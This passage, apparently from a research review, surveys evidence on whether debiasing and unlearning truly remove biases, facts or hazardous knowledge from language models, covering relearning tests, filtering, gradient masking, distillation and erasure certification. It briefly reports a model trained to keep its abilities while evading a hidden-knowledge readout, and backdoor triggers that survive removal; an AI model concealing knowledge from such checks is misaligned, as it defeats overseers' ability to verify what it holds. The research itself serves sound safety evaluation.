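Different biases within a language share more neurons than the same biases do across languages. In the models Gamboa and colleagues studied, the overlap between two kinds of bias, such as age and disability, ranged from 11.4% to 80.8%. A change aimed at one bias can therefore easily affect another. Martra and colleagues zeroed five neurons that responded to age in Salamandra, a model trained largely on Spanish. Its score for religion on ambiguous Spanish questions moved from −9.7% to −14.8%, which means that it leaned even further against religious stereotypes than before.

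Chand and colleagues measured such side effects on a larger scale. They applied four debiasing methods to ten models, targeting one bias at a time (gender, profession, race or religion) and testing all four. Only one method, BiasEdit, changed the weights. Two others projected out a bias direction while the model ran, and the fourth added an instruction to the prompt.

The main measure was a combined score that is higher when a model chooses stereotypes and anti-stereotypes about equally often and favors meaningful sentences. The score for the targeted bias improved significantly in only 20.6% of the 160 experiments. Scores for the other biases worsened significantly in 31.5% of the tests. When the target was race, for instance, its combined score fell by an average of 1.7 points, and the score for profession fell by 3.2.

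These figures do not give a rate for weight surgery, because they pool all four methods. A fall in the combined score can also mean that the model has become less coherent, not more biased. Religion showed some of the largest side effects in both directions, but the benchmark has only 78 items on religion, compared with 976 on race, so some of these effects could be due to chance. The study does show that testing only the targeted bias is not enough. One BiasEdit run that greatly reduced an untargeted bias also lowered the language score by more than 20 points.

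### Harder questions and longer conversations

Liu and colleagues' own method, BiasUnlearn, is closer to ordinary fine-tuning than to targeted weight editing. It trains LoRA matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. The training uses NPO to make stereotyped sentences less likely and ordinary training to make their opposites more likely. Whenever the score for one kind of bias drops below 50%, the method swaps the two sets of sentences to raise the score again. On Llama 3, BiasUnlearn lowered the overall stereotype score from 67.7% to 51.7% and the language score by only 0.4 points.

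The swapping shows that the method is meant to balance stereotypes, which it can do without removing them from the model. On BBQ, the treated models were less biased than before, but their bias scores were still much higher on ambiguous questions than on clear ones. Liu and colleagues conclude that models rely on stereotypes when there is no clear answer. But the StereoSet sentences used in training leave the answer open too, so ambiguity can't be the whole explanation. The model also has to choose an answer on BBQ, while BiasUnlearn's training only adjusts the probabilities of sentences.

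Nadeem, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Fairness Evaluation and Inference Level Mitigation in LLMs*, found that untreated models became more biased as a conversation went on. A model might refuse a biased question asked in one message but go along with the same idea when a user spread it over several. Nadeem and colleagues argue that permanently removing neurons is a poor remedy, because the same neuron may carry a bias in one conversation and useful information in another. They propose a mask that temporarily weakens neurons while the model writes, without changing its weights.

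Their results do not show that neuron removal fails particularly badly in conversations. In a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, permanent pruning reduced the average bias score across the categories of a single-question test from 39.6 to 27.9, a fall of 29%. On a test with several turns, it reduced the average from 43.8 to 32.6, a fall of 26%. The two tests measure different things, but on both, well over half the original score remained.

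Language models can show more bias when they compare texts side by side than when they judge them one at a time. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, used 2,019 pairs of tweets with the same meaning, one in African-American Vernacular English and one in Standard American English. They asked three models to rate each tweet's author on twelve traits, including intelligence, politeness and laziness. The models generally gave the African-American versions worse ratings, and the gap widened when they rated both tweets together. For DeepSeek-V3, the average gap, measured relative to its variation between pairs, was 52% larger in the side-by-side test.

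All three models had already received ordinary safety training, which is meant to discourage racist output. Kondapally and colleagues then fine-tuned the Llama model with LoRA to give both versions of a tweet the same ratings. When the model rated tweets separately, this reduced the gap between the two versions for half of the traits, though the paper is inconsistent about which half. When it rated them side by side, the gap shrank for four traits and grew for eight. The target ratings came from tweets rated separately, so the training may have taught the model to give certain scores in that format without changing how it judges the dialects. A direct edit to the weights could fail in the same way if it were tested only on texts rated separately, though this experiment didn't include such an edit. That failure would matter for uses such as hiring, where a model may have to rank applicants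 against each other.

### Would further training or compression bring a bias back?

None of the debiasing experiments above included further training or quantization of the debiased model. They therefore provide little evidence on whether these procedures, which brought back much unlearned text, would also bring back a removed bias.

In the closest experiment, Liu and colleagues moved a debiasing change from one model to another. They trained BiasUnlearn's added matrices on the base versions of Llama 3 and Mistral, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions, and attached them to the instruction-tuned versions. The stereotype score fell from 66.0% to 50.8% in Llama and from 65.2% to 53.6% in Mistral. Debiasing the instruction-tuned models directly gave 48.4% and 49.2%. Liu and colleagues infer that biases form during pretraining and that ordinary fine-tuning doesn't alter them.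 They expect models fine-tuned from an unbiased base model to be essentially unbiased too.

The experiment doesn't test that prediction, because the fine-tuning came first and the debiasing afterwards. A company that downloads a debiased model and fine-tunes it would reverse the order, and the fine-tuning could weaken the debiasing, just as it weakened many knowledge edits. The transfer shows only that the two changes can work together in the same network.

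Quantization is also a risk, because BiasUnlearn uses the NPO loss, and some models treated with versions of NPO recovered much of the removed text when quantized to 4 bits. An engineer could avoid part of this risk by keeping the added matrices separate and at full precision. If the engineer merges them into the main weights first, rounding may erase small changes.

The relearning test is also harder to apply to a bias than to facts. It needs items that reveal almost nothing about each other, and stereotypes about different jobs are related. A debiased model retrained on stereotypes about nurses and engineers might start to stereotype receptionists and pilots even if no trace of the old bias had survived. Retraining on text unrelated to gender would avoid this problem, because if the stereotypes then returned, the model must have kept them.

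## Which removals have held up under testing?

Some removals have survived retraining that undoes most unlearning methods. The most durable ones kept the unwanted content out of the training data or confined it during training to weights that engineers could delete later. Two 2026 methods for finished models also did well, and in the best cases accuracy after retraining was close to guessing. Later work has found weaknesses in some of these approaches.

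### A readout that found no hidden answers

*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* looks for answers that a model has but does not give. It adapts the Concealed Information Test, in which an examiner mixes a true detail of a crime with plausible decoys and watches for a stronger reaction to the true one. The paper uses the options of a multiple-choice question as the details, and treats the model's activation at the last token of each option as the reaction.

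The method starts with questions the model answers correctly. For each one, it subtracts the average vector of the wrong options from the vector of the correct option. The average of these differences is a direction, w. On a new question, the readout picks the option whose vector x gives the largest value of wᵀx. If a model encodes the correct answer but doesn't output it, the readout should still pick it.

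The table shows how often it did so, for questions that the model could originally answer and for questions that it never could.

| Model and treatment | Questions it could answer | Questions it never could |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (9B), trained to answer wrongly | 85% | 30% |
| Gemma 2 (9B), circuit breaking | 90% | about 30% |
| Gemma 2 (9B), RMU | 39% | 35% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B), RMU | 36% | 35% |
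| Qwen 2.5 (7B), NPO | 38% | 35% |

Circuit breaking trains a model so that its activations for unwanted text move away from their original directions, but the readout still recovered the answers. After RMU and NPO, the readout did little or no better than on questions whose answers the model had never learned. The removal was less complete in Zephyr, where the readout's score fell from 91% to 46% after RMU and to 51% after NPO.

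This is good evidence that these methods do more than block the output. But the readout measures only activations, which RMU is designed to disturb, so the answers could still be in the weights. The paper acknowledges that light retraining can restore some of the knowledge. The NPO result is harder to explain by disturbed activations, because NPO's loss depends only on output probabilities. However, the NPO models came from other researchers and had lost more knowledge than intended, so general damage may account for part of the drop.

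Even the paper's own RMU model, which was trained to unlearn only cybersecurity, lost some other knowledge. Its readout fell from 91% to 68% on biology and from 76% to 51% on chemistry. A model can also learn to evade the readout. One model trained for the paper kept its abilities while its readout fell to the level for unknown questions.

*BLADE* withstood paraphrased questions, jailbreak prompts and optimized strings of text, but not retraining on the forgotten data. Because a method can resist many kinds of prompts and still fail after retraining, the remaining methods in this section matter mainly for how they performed in retraining tests.

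### Knowledge left in the embeddings

Most methods for removing a concept change the MLPs and leave the token embeddings unchanged. Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026) suspected in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* that the unchanged embeddings make removed knowledge easier to relearn. For instance, the embedding of "Hogwarts" already carries information about Harry Potter before the first layer runs.

Their method, EMBER, describes each embedding as a sum of features, where each feature is a direction shared by a small group of tokens. It keeps the features that occur mainly in tokens from text about the concept, and a language model checks that those tokens fit. EMBER then changes each affected embedding e to

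e′ = e − δ × (the part of e made up of the concept's features)

Setting δ to 1 removes exactly that part. A larger δ pushes the embedding past that point, which often worked better.

Suslik and colleagues removed 18 concepts, one at a time, and after each removal retrained the models on a few paragraphs about that concept. The table gives accuracy on four-option questions for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. CRISP fine-tunes a model to suppress features found with a sparse autoencoder, and SNMF removes directions from the MLP weights.

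| Method | Concept, before retraining | Concept, after retraining | Similar subjects, before retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | – | 92% |
| RMU | 23% | 70% | 78% |
| RMU with EMBER | 22% | 47% | 82% |
| CRISP | 37% | 76% | 77% |
| CRISP with EMBER | 27% | 52% | 79% |
| SNMF with EMBER | 29% | 35% | 76% |

Guessing would give 25%, so after SNMF with EMBER and retraining, the model had about a sixth of its original lead over guessing. It may have learned some of that during retraining, if the paragraphs contained answers to the questions.

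EMBER also lowered accuracy on the concept to 46% without any change to the MLPs. Adding random noise of the same size to the same embeddings lowered it only to 77%. This supports the claim that the embeddings hold some of the knowledge, but a model that can no longer interpret "Hogwarts" would also fail questions about Hogwarts, even if its later layers still had the answers. Suslik and colleagues acknowledge that editing English tokens would not stop a model from reaching the concept through another language. Splitting the name into unusual tokens might also get around the edit, as it did for many knowledge edits.

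EMBER changed at most 174 tokens in Llama's vocabulary, and most of the damage was close to the removed concept. A Gemma model could still describe Prince Harry after Harry Potter was removed. After Valentine's Day was removed, the Llama model could describe the scent of a rose but got stuck in a loop when asked for a romantic film. SNMF with EMBER also lowered Llama's MMLU score from 65.0% to 60.4%.

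### Changes that retraining does not easily reverse

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* examines why retraining restores unlearned material so quickly. The researchers used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In Llama 3.1, a few dominant directions accounted for most of the variation in the activations for the unwanted text. Unlearning changed the activations mainly along these directions, and retraining often reversed more than 90% of that change. Changes along the minor directions were more likely to survive retraining.

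A simplified mathematical model explains the difference. If σ² is the variance along a direction, retraining for T steps should reverse about

1 − exp(−cσ²T)

of the change along it, where c is a constant. By the time retraining has reversed 90% of a change along one direction, it will have reversed only about 2% along a direction with a hundredth of the variance.

The paper's method, minor component unlearning (MCU), subtracts the mean direction and the most dominant components from the activations before computing the unlearning loss. Changing the activations along those directions then no longer reduces the loss, so training has to change the minor components. The researchers added MCU to several existing methods, including MLP Breaking, which pushes the MLPs' outputs to be at right angles to the original outputs, and collapse of irrelevant representations (CIR), which removes dominant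 components from each weight update.

The table shows accuracy on the held-out facts in Deeb and Roger's relearning test. The first row gives the original model's accuracy for comparison.

| Method | Hazardous biology | Cybersecurity | Event dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 64.0% | 57.6% | 68.4% |
| MLP Breaking | 58.8% | 55.8% | 51.5% |
| MLP Breaking, MCU | 57.5% | 52.0% | 49.5% |
| MLP Breaking, CIR | 29.7% | 37.2% | 39.4% |
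| MLP Breaking, CIR, MCU | 26.4% | 31.6% | 30.9% |

With both additions, accuracy stayed within about seven points of guessing, and the model's MMLU score fell by at most 1.3 points. CIR accounts for most of the improvement. MCU does little alone but lowers accuracy by another 3 to 9 points when combined with CIR. Subtracting the same number of random directions left accuracy on cybersecurity at 37.6%, so the choice of directions matters too.

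This is one of the best results for a finished model, but the paper's formula implies that it may be suppression. A change along a minor direction takes longer to reverse, but enough retraining would reverse it. The researchers argue that this would not happen in practice because the updates from different examples mostly cancel out along minor directions. They leave tests with quantization and adversarial prompts to future work.

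### Training a new network on the old one's outputs

In distillation, a student model learns to imitate a teacher model's outputs. A student that starts from random weights contains none of the old content, so it can learn only what the teacher's outputs convey. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested whether this makes unlearning last.

The researchers trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs in both languages, until the two gave almost identical probabilities. When they trained both on Korean, the bilingual model relearned it much faster than the English-only model learned it. A third model, which started from random weights and learned to copy the same outputs, picked up Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. The same pattern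 appeared with models trained to lose multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction.

In this experiment, a model's outputs matched those of its retrained reference almost perfectly, but the model still contained what the reference lacked. Better training on outputs could not have fixed this, because the outputs already had almost no differences to train on.

In practice engineers have no such reference to copy, so Lee and colleagues used unlearned models as teachers. The students relearned the removed content much more slowly than their teachers, and in some cases about as slowly as a model that had never seen it. How well the students resisted relearning depended on the quality of the teacher. On arithmetic, the teacher unlearned with RMU had 6.8% accuracy on the unwanted operations and only 62% on the others, and its student was less resistant than those of other teachers.

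Training a student from scratch is expensive, so the researchers also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it by distillation. Their method, UNDO, replaces its weights θ with

θ′ = (1 − α)θ + αβN

where N is random noise and β sets its size. The larger α is, the more of the old network disappears and the more training the repair needs. At the strongest setting, UNDO matched a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data for 60 to 80% of the computation. It needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data.

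That comparison covers small models and up to 500 steps of retraining. When UNDO was used to remove hazardous knowledge from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, it slowed relearning but lowered the MMLU score by 4.88% on average, and other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect that the repair was too short, because it used only 0.015% as much data as the original training.

### Leaving the content out of the training data

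Filtering the training data aims to keep knowledge out of a model's weights rather than remove it later, so it provides a benchmark for removal methods. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on data filtered to exclude knowledge related to biological threats.

The stricter filter discarded every document that contained at least two terms from a list of keywords. This removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.36% in the final stage. In the final stage, a gentler version ran these documents through a small classifier and kept the harmless ones. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model. The filtered models did no worse on unrelated tasks.

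The researchers then trained the models on scientific text about the excluded subject. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as the best safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text did not change the filtered models' scores, but it quickly undid circuit breaking.

Filtered models still answered questions well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Circuit breaking reduced this ability, but no combination of defences worked when testers both retrained the model and supplied the passage.

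O'Brien and colleagues also tried to replace the missing knowledge with false information by mixing rewritten scientific documents into the final stage of training. This gave no convincing benefit and often raised the filtered models' scores on the questions. They suspect that the documents did not convey a coherent false belief because each was rewritten separately. In Slocum and colleagues' more successful experiments, all the documents for each belief drew on the same description of a false world.

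Filtering may gain more from scale than unlearning does. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) compared filtering with RMU, an unlearning method, on medical text in models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. At the largest size, RMU models needed two-thirds as many tokens to recover as models trained without the medical documents, and a thirteenth as many as models trained with individual medical tokens removed. The gap grew with model size.

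### How far does filtering protect a model?

Some later results are less favourable for filtering. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) found that filtering could be reversed with relatively few resources in models trained on protein sequences rather than text. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) showed that the advantage of O'Brien and colleagues' filtered model could disappear or reverse after a change to the weights that left the model's answers the same.

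Rosati and colleagues' experiments were much shorter than the original ones, with 293 training updates, so they don't show that the filtered model would have failed the longer test. Their mathematical argument is more general. They construct a model whose internal representation carries no information about the removed answers but which relearns them in a single step. How fast a model relearns depends on how its weights are arranged as well as on what information they hold, so relearning speed alone doesn't reliably show whether the information was erased. Deeb and Roger avoid part of this problem by testing the model on facts that the retraining did not include.

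Engineers can also make a model learn content more slowly than a model never trained on it. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, repeatedly applied gradient ascent to suppress medical knowledge while training a 1-billion-parameter model on filtered data. To predict medical papers as well as a model trained on unfiltered data, it needed more than 20 times as many tokens of such papers as a model trained on filtered data without gradient ascent. Filtering had already left out most of the medical text, so much of the extra resistance probably comes from weights that are hard to retrain on this subject, not from further removal.

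### Confining the content to weights that can be deleted

Any filter misses some documents, and a model can learn from them. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method that lets the model learn the unwanted content but controls where in the network it is stored. The method masks training updates to limit which weights each piece of text can change, so engineers can later delete the part of the network that holds the content.

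Shilov, Cloud and colleagues developed a version called selective gradient masking in a fellowship programme run by Anthropic (*Beyond Data Filtering*, 2025). They reserve a few attention heads and MLP neurons in each layer for the unwanted subject. Text labelled as unwanted can change only the reserved weights. For some of the other text, the model runs with the reserved weights set to zero, so that the rest of the network learns to work without them. The remaining text trains the whole network as usual. After training, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero permanently.

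The researchers used this method to remove biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, then retrained it on biology articles. The table shows how much biology text each model needed to predict such articles as well as an ordinary model.

| Method | Biology tokens needed |
|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and environment | 92 million |
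| Selective gradient masking | 92 million |

The masked model was therefore as durable as the more strictly filtered one, but it kept more knowledge of medicine and chemistry. It may have resisted recovery partly because it was a slightly weaker model overall. When Shilov and colleagues compared it with filtered models that had been trained less and had similar general ability, its recovery eventually matched that of the model filtered only for biology. Masking also needs about 5 to 6% more computation to reach the same general performance.

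The method's main advantage over filtering is that it tolerates mislabelled text. In a smaller model trained on English and Spanish stories, the researchers left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled. After they deleted the weights reserved for Spanish, the model's Spanish was only as good as if it had trained on 965,000 of those tokens, or 0.7%. Once the reserved weights had begun to specialize in Spanish, unlabelled Spanish text also changed mainly those weights.

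These models are tiny by current standards, and the tests measured how well they predicted text, not how well they answered questions. The method also doesn't carry over directly to a finished model. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applied the same masking rule to a trained mixture-of-experts model, which divides work among separate MLPs called experts. The researchers added new experts, trained them to hold the hazardous knowledge, and then deleted them. With masking alone, the model still answered 68.4% of the hazardous-knowledge questions correctly after the deletion, because the original experts still contained that knowledge. Other techniques moved more of it into the new experts, but a substantial part remained in the original ones until a separate cleanup stage.

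### What do the durable removals share, and what do they cost?

The durable methods all work on the weights or activations where the content would otherwise survive, instead of only training the model to stop giving the answer. EMBER changes embeddings that earlier methods skipped, and CIR and MCU avoid the changes that retraining reverses most easily. Distillation discards or damages the old weights, while filtering and masking keep most of the content out of the weights that the engineers retain. Lee and colleagues' experiment is the clearest evidence that working on the weights matters, because their two student models gave nearly the same outputs and differed only in their starting weights.

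On a model that is already trained, the removal methods that need less computation tend to damage knowledge outside the removed subject. SNMF with EMBER lowered accuracy on similar subjects from 92% to 76%. CIR and MCU appear to do much less damage, but their tests covered general knowledge and ordinary text, not harmless questions close to the removed subject. In the experiments where distillation worked best, it took more than half as much computation as training a new model.

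Filtering and masking add only a few per cent to the cost of training, but engineers must decide what to exclude before they start. If they discover an unwanted belief after training, they have to train a new model. They also need to find the text responsible. Keywords can pick out many documents about virology, but a social bias may come from millions of ordinary sentences that nobody would think to label. These experiments targeted fields of knowledge, languages, arithmetic, dates and well-known topics such as Harry Potter, and none tried to remove a social bias.

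## What evidence would show that something is gone?

Content has been erased if no test recovers it better than the same test would from a model that never learned it. Nobody can run every test, so a failed recovery shows only that one attempt didn't work. For example, after ELM was used to remove hazardous biology knowledge, translating the prompts or rewriting them as verse did not recover it, but adding irrelevant filler text recovered most of it. One successful recovery can refute a claim of erasure, but only if a model that never learned the content does worse on the same test.

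A failed recovery is stronger evidence that content is gone if the test can find content that is still there. Testers can check this on a model that certainly contains hidden content, as Deeb and Roger did when they froze the layers that had learned a set of birthdays. Testing more items also strengthens the evidence. If testers draw 100 removed facts at random and recover none, the same test might still recover about 3% of all the removed facts, because a test with that recovery rate would fail on all 100 about one time in 20.

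### A comparison with retraining

Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting by Rewriting*, show why a test score means little without a retrained model to compare it with. They used 14 methods to make a small image classifier forget the handwritten digit 3, and trained five reference models on data without any 3s. Twelve of the methods cut accuracy on 3s to 0%, the same as the reference models' accuracy.

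The researchers then ran two recovery tests. In the first, they froze the network and fitted a new last layer on labelled images of all ten digits, including 3s. In the second, they used a single linear map to convert the network's last hidden features into the original network's, then used the original's last layer to classify the digit. The table gives accuracy on 3s for some of the methods, with the range across the five references in brackets.

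| Network | Ordinary test | New last layer | Mapped to the original's features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.8% | 97.5% | 97.1% |
| Retrained reference | 0% | 95.3% (94–96%) | 58.6% (47–71%) |
| Output for "3" deleted | 0% | 97.5% | 97.1% |
| Fine-tuning | 0% | 97.7% | 84.1% |
| Fine-tuning that favours small weights | 0% | 94.9% | 86.3% |
| SalUn (training on random labels) | 0% | 97.6% | 95.3% |
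| LEACE | 0% | 79.4% | 4.5% |

With a new last layer, the reference recognized 95.3% of the 3s. It had learned to detect strokes and curves from the other digits, so the new layer only had to learn which combination to call "3". The model whose output for "3" had been deleted scored 97.5%. Nearly everything it had learned about 3s survived, because the deletion changed no hidden layer, but a score only 2.2 points above the reference's is poor evidence of that.

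The mapping test separates the networks better. The fine-tuned network scored 84.1%, about 25 points above the reference's 58.6%, and that excess is the evidence of residue. The reference's score shows how much the original network's last layer contributes to the result. Fine-tuning that favours small weights matched the references on the new-layer test but not on the mapping test, so matching on one test is not enough to show that something is gone.

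LEACE fell far below the references on both tests. It had removed features that a network would normally learn from the other digits. An observer could tell such a network from one that had never seen a 3, so the lower scores don't indicate better forgetting.

The new-layer test works better on harder images. After SalUn was used to make a larger network forget cats in a collection of small photographs, a new last layer recovered 87.6% of cats, compared with 65.8% in the reference networks. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested no language models, so these figures don't show how much a language model would retain.

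### Problems with the reference

Two reference models trained on the same data also differ from each other. In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, Yang and Yeung (2026) taught small language models a few invented facts and trained reference models on the same text minus the facts to be forgotten. They then rebuilt some of the references from scratch and compared the log-probabilities that the copies gave to each fact. For nine facts in ten, the difference was below a limit that ranged from 0.82 to 2.92 nats across five model families, where one nat means that one probability is about 2.7 times the other. A tester with only one reference could mistake differences of this size for traces of a removed fact.

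A reference model may also contain the content it is supposed to lack. Bhattacharjee and colleagues planted backdoors in image classifiers by adding a trigger, such as a small white patch, to 1% of the training images and giving those images a false label. The classifiers then gave that label to any image with the trigger. The researchers assumed that a defender would know about only a tenth of the altered images. When they retrained without that tenth, the trigger still worked in 76% to 100% of cases. A reference model for a removed belief could fail in the same way if engineers left out only the documents that stated the belief and the model learned it from other documents.

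Training a reference for a large language model is usually too expensive. Researchers can instead teach a model invented facts and use the model from before this training as the reference. But Deeb and Roger suspected that facts learned this late are easier to remove than facts from the model's original training.

### When a successful recovery proves little

A prompt can supply the answer, as the Wikipedia summaries in Xie and colleagues' tests may have done. Testers can check for this by giving the same prompt to a model that never learned the fact.

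Retraining can itself teach the answer, sometimes very quickly. In one of the backdoor experiments, the trigger was a faint noise pattern blended into the photograph. Bhattacharjee and colleagues edited the last layer to remove the backdoor, then trained the network on small batches that contained a few triggered images. They did the same with a network that had never been trained on the trigger.

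| Training steps | Edited network obeys the trigger | Clean network obeys the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 0% |
| 1 | 100% | 1% |
| 5 | 100% | 88% |
| 10 | 100% | 98% |

The contrast after one step is strong evidence that the edited network still contained the backdoor, but the test shows almost nothing after ten steps. The researchers also trained the edited network on a new trigger of the same kind, which worked only 1% of the time after one step, so the edit had not simply made the network quicker to learn any trigger.

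A linear probe can learn the answer from its own training data. When the researchers fitted a new last layer to the clean network using the triggered images, the blended trigger worked in 57.5% of cases, although the layers beneath had not been trained on it. The white patch worked in 1.5%. A probe score of 60% would therefore be strong evidence of residue for the patch but not for the blended trigger.

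The model may also guess the answer. On TOFU, a benchmark of invented authors, Yang and Yeung found that a reference model trained without the authors to be forgotten still gave correct answers about them log-probabilities of roughly −0.5 to −2, compared with about −8 for other new questions. The remaining biographies share a style from which the model can infer much of a missing answer. An unlearned model that gives these answers some probability may therefore have forgotten as much as a model retrained without those authors.

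### A strong prompt needs a strong baseline

Recovery rates usually compare an altered model with the original model's answers to ordinary questions, but those answers may understate what the original could produce. Baser and colleagues gave unedited models the prefixes that MEMENTO had learned from edited ones. Average recall rose from 35.8% to 55.1% when another language model judged the answers, and from 21.1% to 50.9% when the response had to begin with the exact expected answer.

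A strong prompt can draw out facts that a model doesn't give in answer to ordinary questions, even when no edit is suppressing them. For a fair comparison, testers should give the same prompt to the edited model, the original model and a reference model.

Hidden knowledge does not account for all of the gain. The stricter score rose by about 30 points and the judged score by about 19, which suggests that the prefix partly taught the models to state their answer immediately. It may also have improved their guesses by teaching them which kinds of answer were common in the dataset. The study did not include a model that had never learned the facts, which would have shown how much guessing contributed. Baser and colleagues caution that recovering an answer doesn't establish that the knowledge is intact in any particular internal representation.

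### Why outputs cannot settle the matter

Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that no score computed from a network's outputs alone can establish erasure. Suppose a network gives exactly the same outputs as a retrained reference. An engineer could add the original network's hidden features to it and connect them to the output with weights of zero. The outputs would stay the same for every input, but a linear probe could read anything from the combined network that it could read from the original. The researchers built such a network for the digit 3, and its outputs matched the reference's exactly.

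The proof covers networks that no ordinary unlearning method would produce, so it doesn't show how often, in practice, a model with good outputs still has traces of what was removed. But ordinary training can produce such a model. In the distillation experiments on Korean, a bilingual model learned to copy an English-only model's outputs almost perfectly, and still relearned Korean much faster.

Looking inside the network gives better evidence but does not prove the content is gone. Testers choose which layers to examine and which probes to use, so they may miss content that is somewhere else. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore describe their layer-by-layer comparison with retrained networks as a diagnostic that cannot rule out that some probe would still find the content.

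Proof is possible when the calculation that produced the weights allows exact deletion. Bhattacharjee and colleagues built image classifiers from features φ that they had designed by hand before seeing any data. Only the last layer depends on the training images:

W = (G + λI)⁻¹B

G and B are the sums of φφᵀ and φyᵀ over the training images, where y encodes the correct label, and λ is a constant. To delete an image, the engineer subtracts its terms from G and B and solves for the weights again, which gives exactly the same weights as retraining. The method also rechecks any later decision that the deletion could change, such as the choice of λ. It matched retraining, up to rounding error, in all 2,400 deletions tested.

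With hand-designed features, the classifier was only 49% accurate on the small photographs. Features from a large pretrained network raised accuracy to 98%, but the guarantee doesn't cover the data that trained that network. A language model learns its internal features from its training text, so an engineer cannot subtract a document from the model in this way.

### Can anyone certify removal without a reference?

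Yang and Yeung tested whether someone could recognize good unlearning without a reference. They define good unlearning as restoring the output distribution that the reference would have. They trained nine models of up to 1.7 billion parameters five times each, and taught each of the 45 resulting models four facts to forget and four to keep. They then used several methods to produce 820 unlearned versions.

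They first tested a common criterion, which compares an unlearned model's output with the reference's on the wordings used in training. On new wordings, models that did well by this criterion still gave the forgotten facts log-probabilities averaging 2.82 nats higher (a factor of about 17 in probability) than a model that had never learned them would. Even with a reference, a tester who reuses the training prompts can approve a model that has only learned to avoid certain sentences.

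Yang and Yeung devised a screen that needs no reference. Using new wordings, it measures how much more probable each forgotten fact is in the unlearned model than in the base model, before training on any invented facts. It then measures the same change for invented facts that no model ever learned. If the forgotten facts gained significantly more probability, the model fails the screen.

The screen can reject a model only if it tests enough facts. With four forgotten facts and four unlearned ones, the eight values can be split into two groups of four in 70 ways, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/70, or about 0.014. A tester who screens 20 models and corrects for the number of tests needs a p-value below 0.0025, so this version could not have rejected any of the 820 models, however much they retained. With 16 unlearned facts and still four forgotten ones, the smallest p-value is 1/4,845,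 or about 0.0002, and the screen rejected 498 models.

The improved screen worked well on models whose contents the researchers knew. It rejected the model that still had the facts in all 45 cases and accepted the reference in 44. But passing it is not evidence of erasure. Of the 322 unlearned models that passed, only 28% differed from the never-learned level by no more than the references differed from each other.

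Yang and Yeung also tried to turn the screen into a certificate by requiring the model to keep the other facts and to return close to its original state when it relearned the forgotten ones. The retrained references met all the requirements in only one of 45 cases. The thresholds were at fault, since even the original model, which had forgotten nothing, usually failed the requirement to keep the other facts.

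They then reset the thresholds using the references' scores. At least one unlearned model qualified for the certificate in 15 of the 45 cases. This version needs a reference, so it no longer answers their original question. Of the 38 models that qualified, 29 were from the Qwen family, which had the widest tolerance because its results varied most across repeated retraining. When they applied the narrowest tolerance to every family, only four models qualified.

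A model that had forgotten nothing could also pass every test that does not involve retraining. The researchers subtracted 10 from the original model's scores for the answers it was meant to forget, just before output, and the model passed all of these tests in 12 of the 45 cases. Brief retraining or an inspection of the network would reveal that nothing had been removed, but the owner of a hosted model may allow neither.

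Their theoretical result shows that, under certain assumptions, a tester without a reference model can reliably pick an adequately unlearned model if and only if the tester can estimate, from what is observable, how low a probability the reference would assign to the forgotten facts. For invented facts unrelated to anything else, other unlearned facts give a good estimate. The estimate fails when the remaining data imply the forgotten fact. On TOFU, the screen rejected every candidate because its threshold required the forgotten facts to be less probable than they are in a retrained model. Most real beliefs are closer to the TOFU case, since other things the model has learned support them.

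### How far can the measures themselves be trusted?

*Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026) compares 20 measures of unlearning, including its own, the Unlearning Depth Score (UDS). UDS uses the original model to test whether an unlearned model's activations still carry an answer it was meant to forget.

The researchers first copy activations from the retrained reference into the original model, one layer at a time. The resulting fall in the answer's log-probability, Δ₁, shows how much the original relies on information at that layer that the reference lacks. They then copy activations from the unlearned model instead and measure the fall Δ₂. If unlearning removed the information, Δ₂ should be as large as Δ₁. The score for one fact is

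UDS = Σ Δ₁ × min(1, max(0, Δ₂/Δ₁)) / Σ Δ₁

The sums cover the layers where Δ₁ exceeds 0.05. A score of 0 means the information is intact, and 1 means the unlearned model's activations harm the answer at least as much as the reference's do.

In one model trained to say it didn't know, the forgotten answer was "historical fiction". At layer 11, Δ₁ was 0.838 and Δ₂ was 0.088, so about a tenth of the information was gone. The fact's overall score was 0.209, but a similar score based on the logit lens was 0.801, which suggests that most of the fact was gone. Unlearning had apparently changed the activations into a form that the unembedding couldn't decode but the original model's later layers could still use.

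Lee and colleagues compared the measures by testing how well each one distinguished 30 models trained on the forgotten data from 30 trained without it, where a score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They also tested whether each measure's results for unlearned models held up after 4-bit quantization and after one pass of retraining on the forgotten data. A measure does well on the retraining test if its score changes by as much in the unlearned model as in the reference model.

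| Measure | Tells trained from untrained | Stable under quantization | Stable under retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| UDS | 0.971 | 0.968 | 0.900 |
| Logit lens | 0.927 | 0.959 | 0.812 |
| Extraction strength | 0.891 | 0.970 | 0.770 |
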